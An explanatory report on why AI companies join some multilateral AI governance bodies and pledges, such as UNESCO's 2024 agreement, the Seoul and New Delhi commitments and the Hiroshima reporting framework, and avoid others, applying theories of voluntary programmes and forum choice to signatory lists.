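# Why firms join some multilateral AI bodies and avoid others

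## The bodies and the ways a firm can take part

Over the past decade, governments have set up dozens of international forums on artificial intelligence. Standing organisations run some of them, including UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the OECD, a grouping of mostly wealthy market economies. Others are summits that move from one host country to the next. The digital-rights group Global Partners Digital counted more than 50 active initiatives in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023). Very few of them aim at binding rules. The rest depend on voluntary cooperation, including from the companies that build AI, which accept some invitations and decline others. Four common explanations for these choices are fear of legal liability, the chance to shape the rules, reputation, and the wishes of a firm's home government.

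In February 2024, at a forum in Kranj, Slovenia, eight organisations signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply its ethical principles when they design and deploy AI. According to UN News' *World News in Brief*, they were Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Telefónica, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the food technology company INNIT. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. Their absence does not prove that they refused, since UNESCO did not announce whom it had approached. Amazon and Anthropic are not opposed to all UN bodies. In July 2026 Amazon's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder took seats on a new UN-backed commission, as Axios reported in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026).

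### What "joining" means

A company cannot become a member of most multilateral bodies (organisations or processes that several governments run together). States are the members and cast the votes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, is a partial exception. It has 194 member states and, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, but only states vote on treaties. In other bodies, a firm that "joins" takes part in one or more of five ways.

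| What the firm does | What it hands over | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Attends or funds a meeting | A speech, staff travel, perhaps a donation | AI summits, the UN's Global Dialogue |
| Advises | An expert's time, often in a personal capacity | OECD expert groups, the UN scientific panel |
| Drafts | Years of staff work on technical texts | ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC |
| Signs | A public promise in the company's own name | UNESCO's 2024 agreement, the Seoul commitments |
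| Reports | Written answers about its own internal practice | The OECD-run Hiroshima questionnaire |

The rows run from least to most demanding, judged by what outsiders can later hold against the firm. A speech leaves little to check. A signatory is a firm that has publicly accepted a voluntary commitment, so journalists and regulators can compare its conduct with the text. A firm that reports goes further, because it describes what it actually does, and others can check that description against the facts. The order is rough. Drafting would come last if the rows were ordered by staff hours, and a vague pledge may bind a company less than a precise remark from its chief executive.

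None of the bodies below can fine a company. If a firm breaks a commitment, any penalty has to come from the press, customers, or a national authority that treats the broken promise as deception.

### UNESCO

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It asks governments to act and does not bind companies. A 2024 agreement extends its principles to the firms that sign it. Signatories accept a duty of due diligence to meet safety standards, identify the harmful effects of their systems, and act to prevent, mitigate or remedy them. They also accept that testing before release is essential, and the agreement calls for risk assessment after release.

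UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, says the agreement "compels", which is too strong a word because the release mentions no audit, deadline or penalty. The release also ties the duty to act on harms to "domestic legislation", so the promise may add little in a country whose law requires little.

The Business Council for Ethics of AI, chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, is a second and more continuous way for firms to take part. It seems to have started as a regional body, because GSMA's *Unlocking the power of ethical AI in sustainable development* calls it the Ibero-American Business Council. Companies join through an agreement with UNESCO, and few have done so. The Australian operator Telstra was only the sixth organisation to join, according to Mobile World Live's *Telstra first in Australia to join UNESCO ethical AI panel*. Members help to design the Ethical Impact Assessment, a tool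 that the Recommendation calls for, and contribute to regional regulation. This gives them some say over how the principles are turned into procedures, which companies that only sign do not have. In 2026 Uruguay set up a national council on the same model.

UNESCO also has a reporting channel, the AI Company Data Initiative, which it runs with the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In March 2026 the two published a report that found wide gaps in how companies govern their use of AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*.

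### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It also produces practical tools, such as a definition of AI, a classification scheme and a way of tracking AI incidents. Companies take part through Business at OECD, a federation of national business associations that represents them in committee, and through individual experts who sit in the OECD's working groups. Since 2008, outside participants have had a formal channel that lets them take part in meetings, see most documents and talk directly with governments. They have no vote and make no commitments. The OECD's work can still shape binding law. For example, the EU's AI Act uses a definition of AI that closely follows the OECD's.

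The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was an attempt to build a separate body around experts. The idea goes back to 2016, when the G7's technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2018, proposed an International Panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. France took up the plan during its presidency and put it to the G7 leaders at Biarritz in 2019. Every G7 member except the United States backed it, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

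The United States dropped its opposition to the new body in 2020 because it wanted to shape it and to gather a coalition that would isolate China. It also wanted the OECD to host the secretariat, and it wanted a different name because the Trump administration disliked that the proposed one resembled the climate panel's. GPAI began that year with fourteen countries and the European Union as founding members.

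According to Brookings, the Global Partnership on AI had three main problems. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw its working groups, so the other member governments felt that the body belonged to its two founders. Funding was also difficult, because the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind to attract members, and it is hard for a government to pay for a centre that another government runs. The third problem was frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that any new body of this sort would need at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

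Confusion about GPAI's purpose probably did the most damage. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy. But several governments, including the United States and some large European ones, had insisted from the start that officials at places like the OECD and the European Commission should set norms, and that GPAI should only supply practical tools for carrying out policy. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone could use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing usable work and attracting people who wanted results.

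GPAI offered companies little. They could not become members, had nothing to sign, and could take part only by having an employee sit among the experts, whose papers governments had no duty to take up. This gave companies little influence over rules and, because GPAI had low visibility, little public credit. Brookings writes about experts and governments and has no figures on companies, so it is only a reasonable guess that firms stayed lukewarm for the same reasons as the experts.

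GPAI, which then had 29 members, merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and kept its name. It now has 46 member countries plus the EU, and each new country pays 20,000 euros a year. Business is more closely involved than before. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, business representatives sit on the Council, which sets strategy, and on the Steering Group, which helps shape the work programme. Business leaders attend the Plenary, which approves that programme, as observers without a vote. More than 500 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society do the technical work.

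### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the summit city, in 2023 under Japan's presidency to address generative AI. The OECD supplied a report on the technology's main risks and opportunities, which the G7's digital ministers endorsed. In October 2023 the leaders published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

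Critics faulted both the EU and the United States for giving outsiders short deadlines and a restrictive format for comments. Global Partners Digital noted that the principles appeared three working days after the last deadline for comments. That left little time to read the comments or revise the text. Any company may say that it follows the code. To make such claims comparable, the OECD later built the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which firms describe how they apply the code.

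The process has since lost some political weight. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later left the process out. At the same summit, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI had a working lunch with the heads of government.

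### Standards committees

Company staff can write the text of technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both private bodies, run a joint committee on AI. National delegations have equal votes on it, as Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. A company takes part through the standards body of a country where it operates, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. That body runs a national committee, sends delegates from it and casts the country's vote. A multinational can take part through several countries at once.

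Industry leads the work at standards bodies, which decide by consensus. Their standards are voluntary, and firms make no commitment to follow them, but a standard can gain legal effect when a law refers to it. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request. Once the EU accepts one as a harmonised standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, and a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance by other means. The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which gives the committees more time.

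ISO and IEC are slow, usually revising a standard only every five years. Companies have still tended to prefer them to the ITU, which also writes technical standards. Critics say the ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and Fort reports that several important participants dropped out, including some major US companies. This is early evidence of venue choice, which means choosing whichever of several overlapping bodies is most likely to give the result one wants.

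### The summits

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The host government draws up the guest list. At Bletchley, the guests were mostly officials and industry leaders, with a few civil society groups, and critics objected that the event favoured private interests.

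In Seoul, the hosts asked companies to make commitments as well as attend. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments each promised to publish a safety framework and to set out which risks they would treat as intolerable. The summit series has no permanent secretariat to check whether they did.

By the New Delhi summit, the event had become as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave speeches, and many AI companies announced deals with Indian partners. The new voluntary commitments covered data on how people use AI and better performance in under-represented languages, and did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, said in Delhi that the United States would "totally reject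 global governance of AI". An American company could attend, sell its products and sign the commitments without defying its own government, because none of the proposals looked like governance.

### The UN's newer processes

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also set what firms may do in each. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write an annual report on the state of the evidence. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an employer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The UN's *FAQ* states that neither body regulates or enforces anything.

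Business groups had lobbied over the first draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms, called it essential that the panel include industry representatives, and wanted companies and states to have an equal opportunity to take part (CCIA, 2025). The International Chamber of Commerce asked that the panel distil existing knowledge and do no new research, and questioned a line that would have had the panel identify "model biases" (ICC, 2025). It also welcomed non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue from being drawn into negotiating text.

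The final resolution limits the panel to existing research and drops the reference to model biases. It reserves no seats for industry. The result suited companies reasonably well, but this does not prove that the lobbying worked, because the states that negotiated the text had their own reasons.

Some panel members come from companies. The UN's *Panel Members* lists researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, a manager at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. The American employers were not following their government's lead. The Inquirer quoted a US representative who objected to the panel and said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Members serve in a personal capacity, which may make it easier for an employer to depart from its government's position, because the company itself does not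 endorse anything.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) are concerned about the same arrangement. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they argue that the panel should publish each member's interests, but stress that they have no evidence of capture. The panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. None is an AI company, although the resolution invites private money and requires that contributions be public.

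The Dialogue requires even less of companies. To register, a company needs a nomination letter on its own letterhead, and individuals without an organisation cannot attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' count of more than 1,000 organisations from outside government at the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs write a non-binding summary. Governments will consult on "common understandings" before the 2027 session in New York, and companies may submit views but will not negotiate.

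In their *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business groups asked governments for infrastructure, access to data and computing power, compatible rules across borders and "market-driven standards". The statement did not commit any individual company to anything.

The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue closed, gives executives a more prominent place. The ITU convenes it, and Rwanda's president and Salesforce's chief executive chair it. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and leaders from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Cohere. They meet once a year and issue calls to action. The commission's *About Us* lists the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI as one of three focus areas, so executives help decide how the commission frames interventions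 that would affect their own companies. Membership involves no published commitment about how a member's company will build or test its models.

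## What theory predicts about joining

It is easier to explain why a company would join a commission that asks for no commitments than why it would publicly take on duties that no law imposes. Economists and political scientists have studied the second question mostly through voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to do more than pollution law requires. Their theories apply less well to AI, because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions but nobody has an equally good measure of how safe an AI model is.

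### Voluntary programmes as clubs

The economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs concerned goods like a golf course or a toll bridge, where the owner can turn away people who don't pay and one visitor's use takes little from another's. Potoski and Prakash applied the theory to companies in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). Some firms would pay for cleaner production if customers, investors and regulators rewarded them for it. Some of these outsiders would like to, but they cannot see inside the factory to tell a clean firm from one that only advertises itself as clean. A programme with a known name and known rules solves part of this problem. Its members share a reputation that other firms cannot use, and their main cost of joining is the cost of following the rules.

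Strict rules make that reputation more valuable but deter firms from joining. *Green Clubs*, a later review by Potoski and Prakash (2013), describes this as a trade-off between stringency and the number of members. Extra members help at first because they make the club's name better known, but once every firm belongs, membership no longer distinguishes anyone. Weak enforcement also does damage, since a firm can join, ignore the rules and enjoy a reputation that other members earned. The remedies are outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. Because the multilateral AI bodies have no power to fine, this theory predicts that participants should gain only modest credit and be strongly tempted to sign and do nothing.

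Firms also have reason to distrust the sponsor, which may tighten the rules once members have invested and leaving has become expensive. A cautious firm might therefore refuse even an easy pledge. Such a firm would worry about steps like the questionnaire that followed the G7's code of conduct.

Outsiders also do not always reward firms for joining. Investors, for example, may punish a company for staying out of a programme that its competitors have joined, but not reward it for taking part. Managers find it hard to justify spending money only to avoid a penalty. If AI pledges work this way, the theory predicts that firms will wait until a few rivals sign and then follow quickly.

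Potoski and Prakash tested the theory in 2005 on ISO 14001, a standard for how a company manages its environmental effects. Setting up the required system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Of the 3,709 American facilities in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. Facilities that received many government inspections were more likely to join than those that received few (a predicted chance of 2.6% against 1.9%), and so were those with better-educated neighbours (3.0% against 1.6%). Facilities with spotless records and those that were always in breach were the least likely to join. The pattern suggests that firms joined where a regulator or a neighbour would notice and where they had room to improve their standing.

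The same data include a test of whether fear of legal punishment kept firms out. An outside audit can uncover violations that a regulator may then punish, and about 25 US states protected firms that promptly disclosed and corrected what their audits found. If this fear kept firms out, more facilities should have joined in the protective states and fewer in states with many environmental lawsuits. Neither factor had a statistically significant effect, although one sentence in the paper's discussion lists litigious climates among the things that encouraged joining. This is weak evidence against the liability explanation, because few facilities had joined and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state protections, so they may not have reassured firms.

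Researchers have also applied club theory to the UN Global Compact, the UN's own corporate responsibility pledge.

### Signalling

In club theory, membership changes what a firm does, but it may only reveal what the firm was already doing. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a costly action can carry information if it costs less for those who have the quality that outsiders are looking for. Suppose signing a pledge brings any firm a benefit *B*, and keeping it costs a careful firm *c* and a careless firm a larger amount, *C*. When *c* < *B* < *C*, only careful firms sign, so outsiders can tell which firms are careful. If the sponsor weakens the text until *C* also falls below *B*, everyone signs and outsiders learn nothing. If the text is so strict that *c* exceeds *B*, no one signs.

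Potoski and Prakash cite Spence for the expectation that credible programmes will mostly attract firms that already did more than the law required. An AI developer that would publish a safety framework anyway, for example, gives up almost nothing by promising to publish one. This selection effect can make a pledge look effective even if it changed nothing, because the signatories already behaved better than other firms before they joined.

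A signal is also more useful to a firm that has few other ways to prove itself. Exporters in countries with weak environmental enforcement are more likely to adopt ISO 14001 when it is common among their foreign customers. By the same reasoning, UNESCO's name should help a small food technology company like INNIT more than it helps Microsoft. That might explain why INNIT signed in Kranj, but not why Microsoft did.

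### Forestalling the law

Firms may also act voluntarily to avoid legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this on the way an established company keeps a rival out of its market. Consumers take the place of the rival. They can enter politics and demand regulation, but this takes time and organisation. In standard models the company deters the rival by making entry less attractive, whereas here firms overinvest in something consumers want. This leaves consumers better off whether or not they organise, but the extra gain from organising becomes too small to justify the effort.

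Their data on toxic chemicals fit the model. Firms cut releases more where the threat of regulation was rising, which the researchers measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups. This measure doesn't distinguish firms trying to forestall regulation from firms protecting their reputations, though, because people who join conservation groups are also the neighbours and customers most likely to care about a firm's image.

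*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, gives more direct evidence from experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Learning of fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Club theory implies that a firm joins to stand out and so prefers a body with few members, but a firm that joins to keep legislators away wants all its competitors to join and may press them to sign. It also has reason to hope that the others will do the work, since non-members benefit too if no law passes. Potoski and Prakash add that forestalling legislation cannot be the whole explanation for voluntary programmes, because campaign groups that are often critical of business set them up too.

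### Choosing among bodies

The theories above concern a firm's choice to join a single programme, but an AI company faces dozens of overlapping bodies. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), call a set of partly overlapping institutions with no agreed ranking a regime complex. They expected governments and other interested parties to take each question to the forum that suited them best, and they found this in the long dispute over who owns plant genes.

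In 1983 developing countries dominated the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which was open to all states, and used it to declare plant genes the common heritage of mankind. American seed and drug companies wanted strong patents. The United States, with some support from the European Union, took the question to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger patent rules. Developing countries then raised the issue again in the negotiations on a biodiversity convention. Broadly the same states belong to the convention and the WTO, but the two sets of rules partly conflict, largely because environment ministries negotiated one and trade ministries the other. By analogy, an AI company should prefer a body whose members and ministries already favor its position. For an American firm, the OECD is probably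 a better fit than a UN process open to every state.

Bodies also differ in how their decisions are used later. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, examined governments that could bring a trade complaint to a regional body, the WTO, or neither. He argues that governments consider where a precedent would be most useful to them later, and that some prefer to set no precedent because other countries could use it against them. Companies run a similar risk. Wording that a firm accepts in a voluntary text may reappear in a statute, as the OECD's definition of AI did in the EU's AI Act. A firm may therefore avoid a body even when it agrees with the draft.

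Busch's account and most of Raustiala and Victor's concern governments, which, unlike companies, can start negotiations and file complaints. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis, 2009) is closer to the position of companies because it includes lobby groups among those who try to choose the set of rules that favours them. For an AI company, venue choice mostly means deciding where to send staff and which body to recommend to its own government.

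### Private power in standard-setting

Technical committees offer firms a more direct kind of influence. According to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010), ISO and IEC produce about 80% of international product standards, and a WTO agreement obliges member states to base product rules on international standards whenever possible. A text written largely by company engineers can therefore become law in many countries, and its wording can determine which firms are able to sell there. In 1986 a Japanese safety standard for skis, requested by the country's young ski industry, excluded every foreign manufacturer's design on the ground that Japanese snow was different.

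Anyone with a stake may in principle take part in standard-setting, although consumer and other non-commercial groups have fewer seats. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli draw on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. They find that a country's economic power matters less to who wins than whether its firms hear about a new standard early and present a united position. European standards bodies help their firms do both for manufactured products, while the American system does not. In a survey from 2001 and 2002, 87% of American respondents and 95% of European ones expected standard-setting to become more international. The great majority of the Europeans thought it should, while the Americans were almost evenly split.

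The American disadvantage may not carry over to AI, because the respondents worked for manufacturers and large AI companies can enter through several national bodies at once. Arriving early probably still matters, because early participants help decide what the draft covers.

### Four candidate causes

These theories can be reduced to four possible causes of a firm's choice.

Liability exposure is the added risk that someone will sue, fine or investigate a firm because of what it signed or disclosed. Court cases over broken public promises determine how large the risk is. If liability drives a firm's choice, the firm will accept a vague text and refuse a precise one from the same sponsor. It should also become more willing to disclose when the law protects disclosures. A firm seeking reputation or influence would have no reason to avoid precise texts, which make its signal more credible and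 its role in drafting more useful.

Agenda control is the power to decide what a body discusses, how its texts are worded, or what it leaves out. Its forms include standards work, venue choice, and forestalling, which keeps an entire subject out of the law. Firms that want this power will join while the text is still open, put up with years of obscure committee work, and lose interest once the text is settled.

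A firm may join to improve its reputation with customers, investors, staff or regulators. Firms that join for this reason will care who else is a member and will announce that they have joined, because an unpublicised seat gives them no reputational benefit.

The theories above give less attention to home-government pressure, the rewards or penalties that a firm expects from its own government. Environmental programmes suggest that this pressure can be strong. Potoski and Prakash describe the EPA's 33/50 programme, whose administrator wrote to selected companies inviting them to cut toxic releases. The agency promised members no special treatment, yet inspection rates fell by 6.6% for firms that joined and rose by 8% for those that did not. Chinese agencies have persuaded firms to adopt ISO 14001. Pressure can also work against joining, as when the Nordic governments resisted a private programme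 for certifying fisheries because they wanted to regulate fishing themselves. If home-government pressure is the main cause, companies from the same country will join or stay out together, and they will change their decision when their government changes its position, even if the text they are asked to accept stays the same.

Government rewards do not guarantee that many firms will join. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the American government programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to the programmes' design. Presumably agencies ask more of a firm before they relax its obligations. This is another reason to consider a programme's demands on firms together with its benefits.

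### A simple decision rule

The four causes and the cost of keeping the promise fit into one sum:

**Value of joining = reputation + influence + government favour − compliance cost − (probability of a legal claim × size of the claim)**

A firm joins if the value of joining exceeds the value of staying out. Staying out often has a positive value because the firm may free-ride, enjoying the benefits of a collective effort without joining or paying for it.

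The table applies the rule to three kinds of invitation. The figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A legal claim costs 100 units in every row.

| Invitation | Reputation | Influence | Government favour | Compliance cost | Expected legal cost | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pledge | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% × 100 = 1 | 2.5 |
| Detailed public report | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% × 100 = 5 | −2 |
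| The same report, with a keener home government | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 2 |
| Drafting seat | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If staying out is worth nothing, the firm signs the pledge and takes the drafting seat, but files the report only when its government cares enough. Legal risk decides whether it files. Without that risk the report would be worth 3 units, so the firm files if it estimates the chance of a claim at below 3%. If its government cares more, the threshold rises to 7%. No lawyer can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 4% one, so two otherwise identical companies could reach opposite decisions.

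Now suppose that competitors' pledges have already calmed legislators, and that this is worth 3 units to a firm that signs nothing. Signing the pledge is worth only 2.5, so the firm does better by not signing. The drafting seat is still worth taking, because an outsider may benefit from a good standard but has no say in its wording.

### Where the rule fails

Whether a company joins may depend on who inside it has to approve the signature. Delmas and Keller (2005) examined whether free-riding within WasteWise, an EPA programme to reduce municipal waste, depended on the resources an organisation gave to environmental work and on support from senior management. In an AI company, the lawyers are held responsible for the legal claim and the policy staff get the credit for a good relationship with a ministry, so the two groups can honestly disagree about whether to join.

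Organisers also choose which firms to invite, as the EPA did and the hosts of AI summits do, so a firm missing from a list may never have been asked. Large firms join voluntary programmes more often than small ones, which may partly reflect whom the organisers wanted.

The terms also affect one another, so adding them up is a simplification. A detailed report earns more credit because outsiders can check it, but a plaintiff could use the same detail against the firm. A friendly regulator rewards the firm and makes an official investigation less likely. Reputation depends on how many others have joined, so a firm's best choice can change even if the firm and the text stay the same.

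The rule multiplies the chance of a claim by its size, so a 1% risk of losing 100 units counts the same as a certain loss of 1. A small company that one lawsuit could bankrupt would give the risk much more weight than that, though a very rich one might not.

The main difficulty is that outsiders can see whether a firm joined but not why. Anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by assuming that the legal risk was large, or an acceptance by assuming that a government was pressing the firm to join. The four causes are useful only where they imply different patterns, which the table sets out.

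| If the main cause is | Firms should | It would count against this if |
|---|---|---|
| Liability exposure | Sign general texts and refuse detailed ones from the same sponsor; disclose more where the law protects disclosures | Firms facing the most lawsuits disclosed as much as the rest |
| Agenda control | Arrive before the text is settled; favour bodies whose texts become law, even obscure ones | Firms mostly joined after the wording was final |
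| Reputational payoff | Publicise their membership; care who else has signed; ignore bodies that no customer or investor has heard of | Firms put most of their effort into work that nobody outside sees |
| Home-government pressure | Act like other firms from the same country; change course when their government does | Firms from one country split over the same invitation, or kept to their choice after a change of government |

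## Which firms joined which bodies

If liability, influence, reputation and government pressure affect firms differently, the public record of who joined what should show it. Most of that record is the signatory lists for UNESCO's 2024 agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, and the commitments that AI developers made in New Delhi in February 2026. Firms take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework by filing a report, so it has no such list. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round.

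### Three lists of names

Eight organisations signed with UNESCO on 5 February 2024, according to Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024). One of them, GSMA, is a trade association, and the other seven are companies.

On 21 May 2024 in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced 16 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The names appear in the copy of the text held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. According to the UK government's official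 page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, and their joining brought the total to 20.

India's electronics and IT ministry counted 13 developers in the New Delhi pledge, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. The Asia Group, a consultancy, dates the pledge to 19 February 2026 in *The Big Picture* (2026) and names 11 of the developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) also count 13 in *For People, Planet, and Progress* and name five, all among those 11.

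The table gives the month each firm joined. "Unclear" means The Asia Group does not name the firm, which could still be one of the other two signatories. The two Chinese firms are marked "no" because DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes Chinese firms as absent from the summit.

| Firm | Home country | UNESCO agreement | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments |
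|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | February 2024 | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Google | United States | No | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | No | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | United States | No | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | No | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Meta | United States | No | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| xAI | United States | No | May 2024 | Unclear |
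| Nvidia | United States | No | February 2025 | Unclear |
| Salesforce | United States | February 2024 | No | Unclear |
| Mistral AI | France | No | May 2024 | Unclear |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | February 2024 | No | Unclear |
| NTT | Japan | No | No | Unclear |
| Sarvam AI | India | No | No | February 2026 |
| Zhipu | China | No | May 2024 | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | No |

Microsoft is on all three lists. It is the only firm that signed both with UNESCO and in Seoul, even though the two lists have 28 entries between them and the signings were only 15 weeks apart.

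Eligibility partly explains which firms joined which bodies. UNESCO's signatories promised to respect human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI, so a payments company such as Mastercard could sign as easily as a software company. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Mastercard and the food technology company INNIT had no such systems.

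Eligibility does not explain why Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta did not sign UNESCO's agreement, since all five design and sell AI and could have signed. Fear of lawsuits is also a poor explanation, because a firm with that fear should prefer UNESCO's general wording to the much more specific Seoul text, which all five accepted. Reputation explains their absence somewhat better, because a company that already meets heads of government gains little from appearing beside a trade association and a food technology start-up. It is also possible that UNESCO never asked them.

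### What an absence can mean

That last possibility affects every "no" in the table. For example, Samsung and Naver signed in Seoul, but LG AI Research, another South Korean developer, did not. LG had signed with UNESCO three months earlier, so it had no general objection to such pledges. It may have declined, missed the deadline, or not been what the hosts considered a frontier developer. Similarly, NTT's line of business did not rule it out of signing with UNESCO, since Telefónica, another telecoms company, signed.

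A firm can also attend without signing. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), China's delegation in Seoul included top companies, but Zhipu was the only Chinese developer on the original list of signatories. The other companies' attendance makes it more likely that they deliberately refused, though the hosts may have asked only some of them to sign.

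The numbers are too small for a statistical test. If two more frontier developers had signed in Kranj, the overlap between UNESCO and Seoul would have tripled. A signature is also weak evidence of motive. Microsoft may have signed all three texts to gain influence, as it has by co-chairing UNESCO's Business Council, or to improve its standing with the governments that buy its software.

### What the signatories promised

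The four schemes ask for quite different things.

| Scheme | Intended participants | Main undertaking | Deadline | Where others can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO agreement | Any organisation that makes, buys, sells or uses AI | Test systems before and after release; prevent and remedy harm, in line with domestic law | None announced | No set channel |
| Seoul commitments | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The company's own publications; more detail for its home government |
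| New Delhi commitments | Frontier model developers | Publish anonymised findings on how people use their AI; improve testing across languages and cultures | The next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, for the usage findings | Existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI | Answer a questionnaire on how the firm manages risk | Rolling; 1 September 2026 for the next OECD review | The OECD's website |

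The Seoul text is the most specific of the three that firms signed. It has eight commitments and a separate list of good practices, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Each company agreed to explain how it chose its thresholds for intolerable risk and what it would do if a model reached one. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

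These promises give companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change. It may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

The Seoul text also gives a special role to a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should seek that government's input on thresholds where appropriate, and should share with it, or with a body it appoints, details they withhold from the public. Britain and South Korea, which sponsored the text, gained no authority over foreign signatories, so a company could sign without answering to any regulator it did not already deal with. That makes the Seoul text fairly safe, despite its detail, for an American firm worried about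 its own government's reaction.

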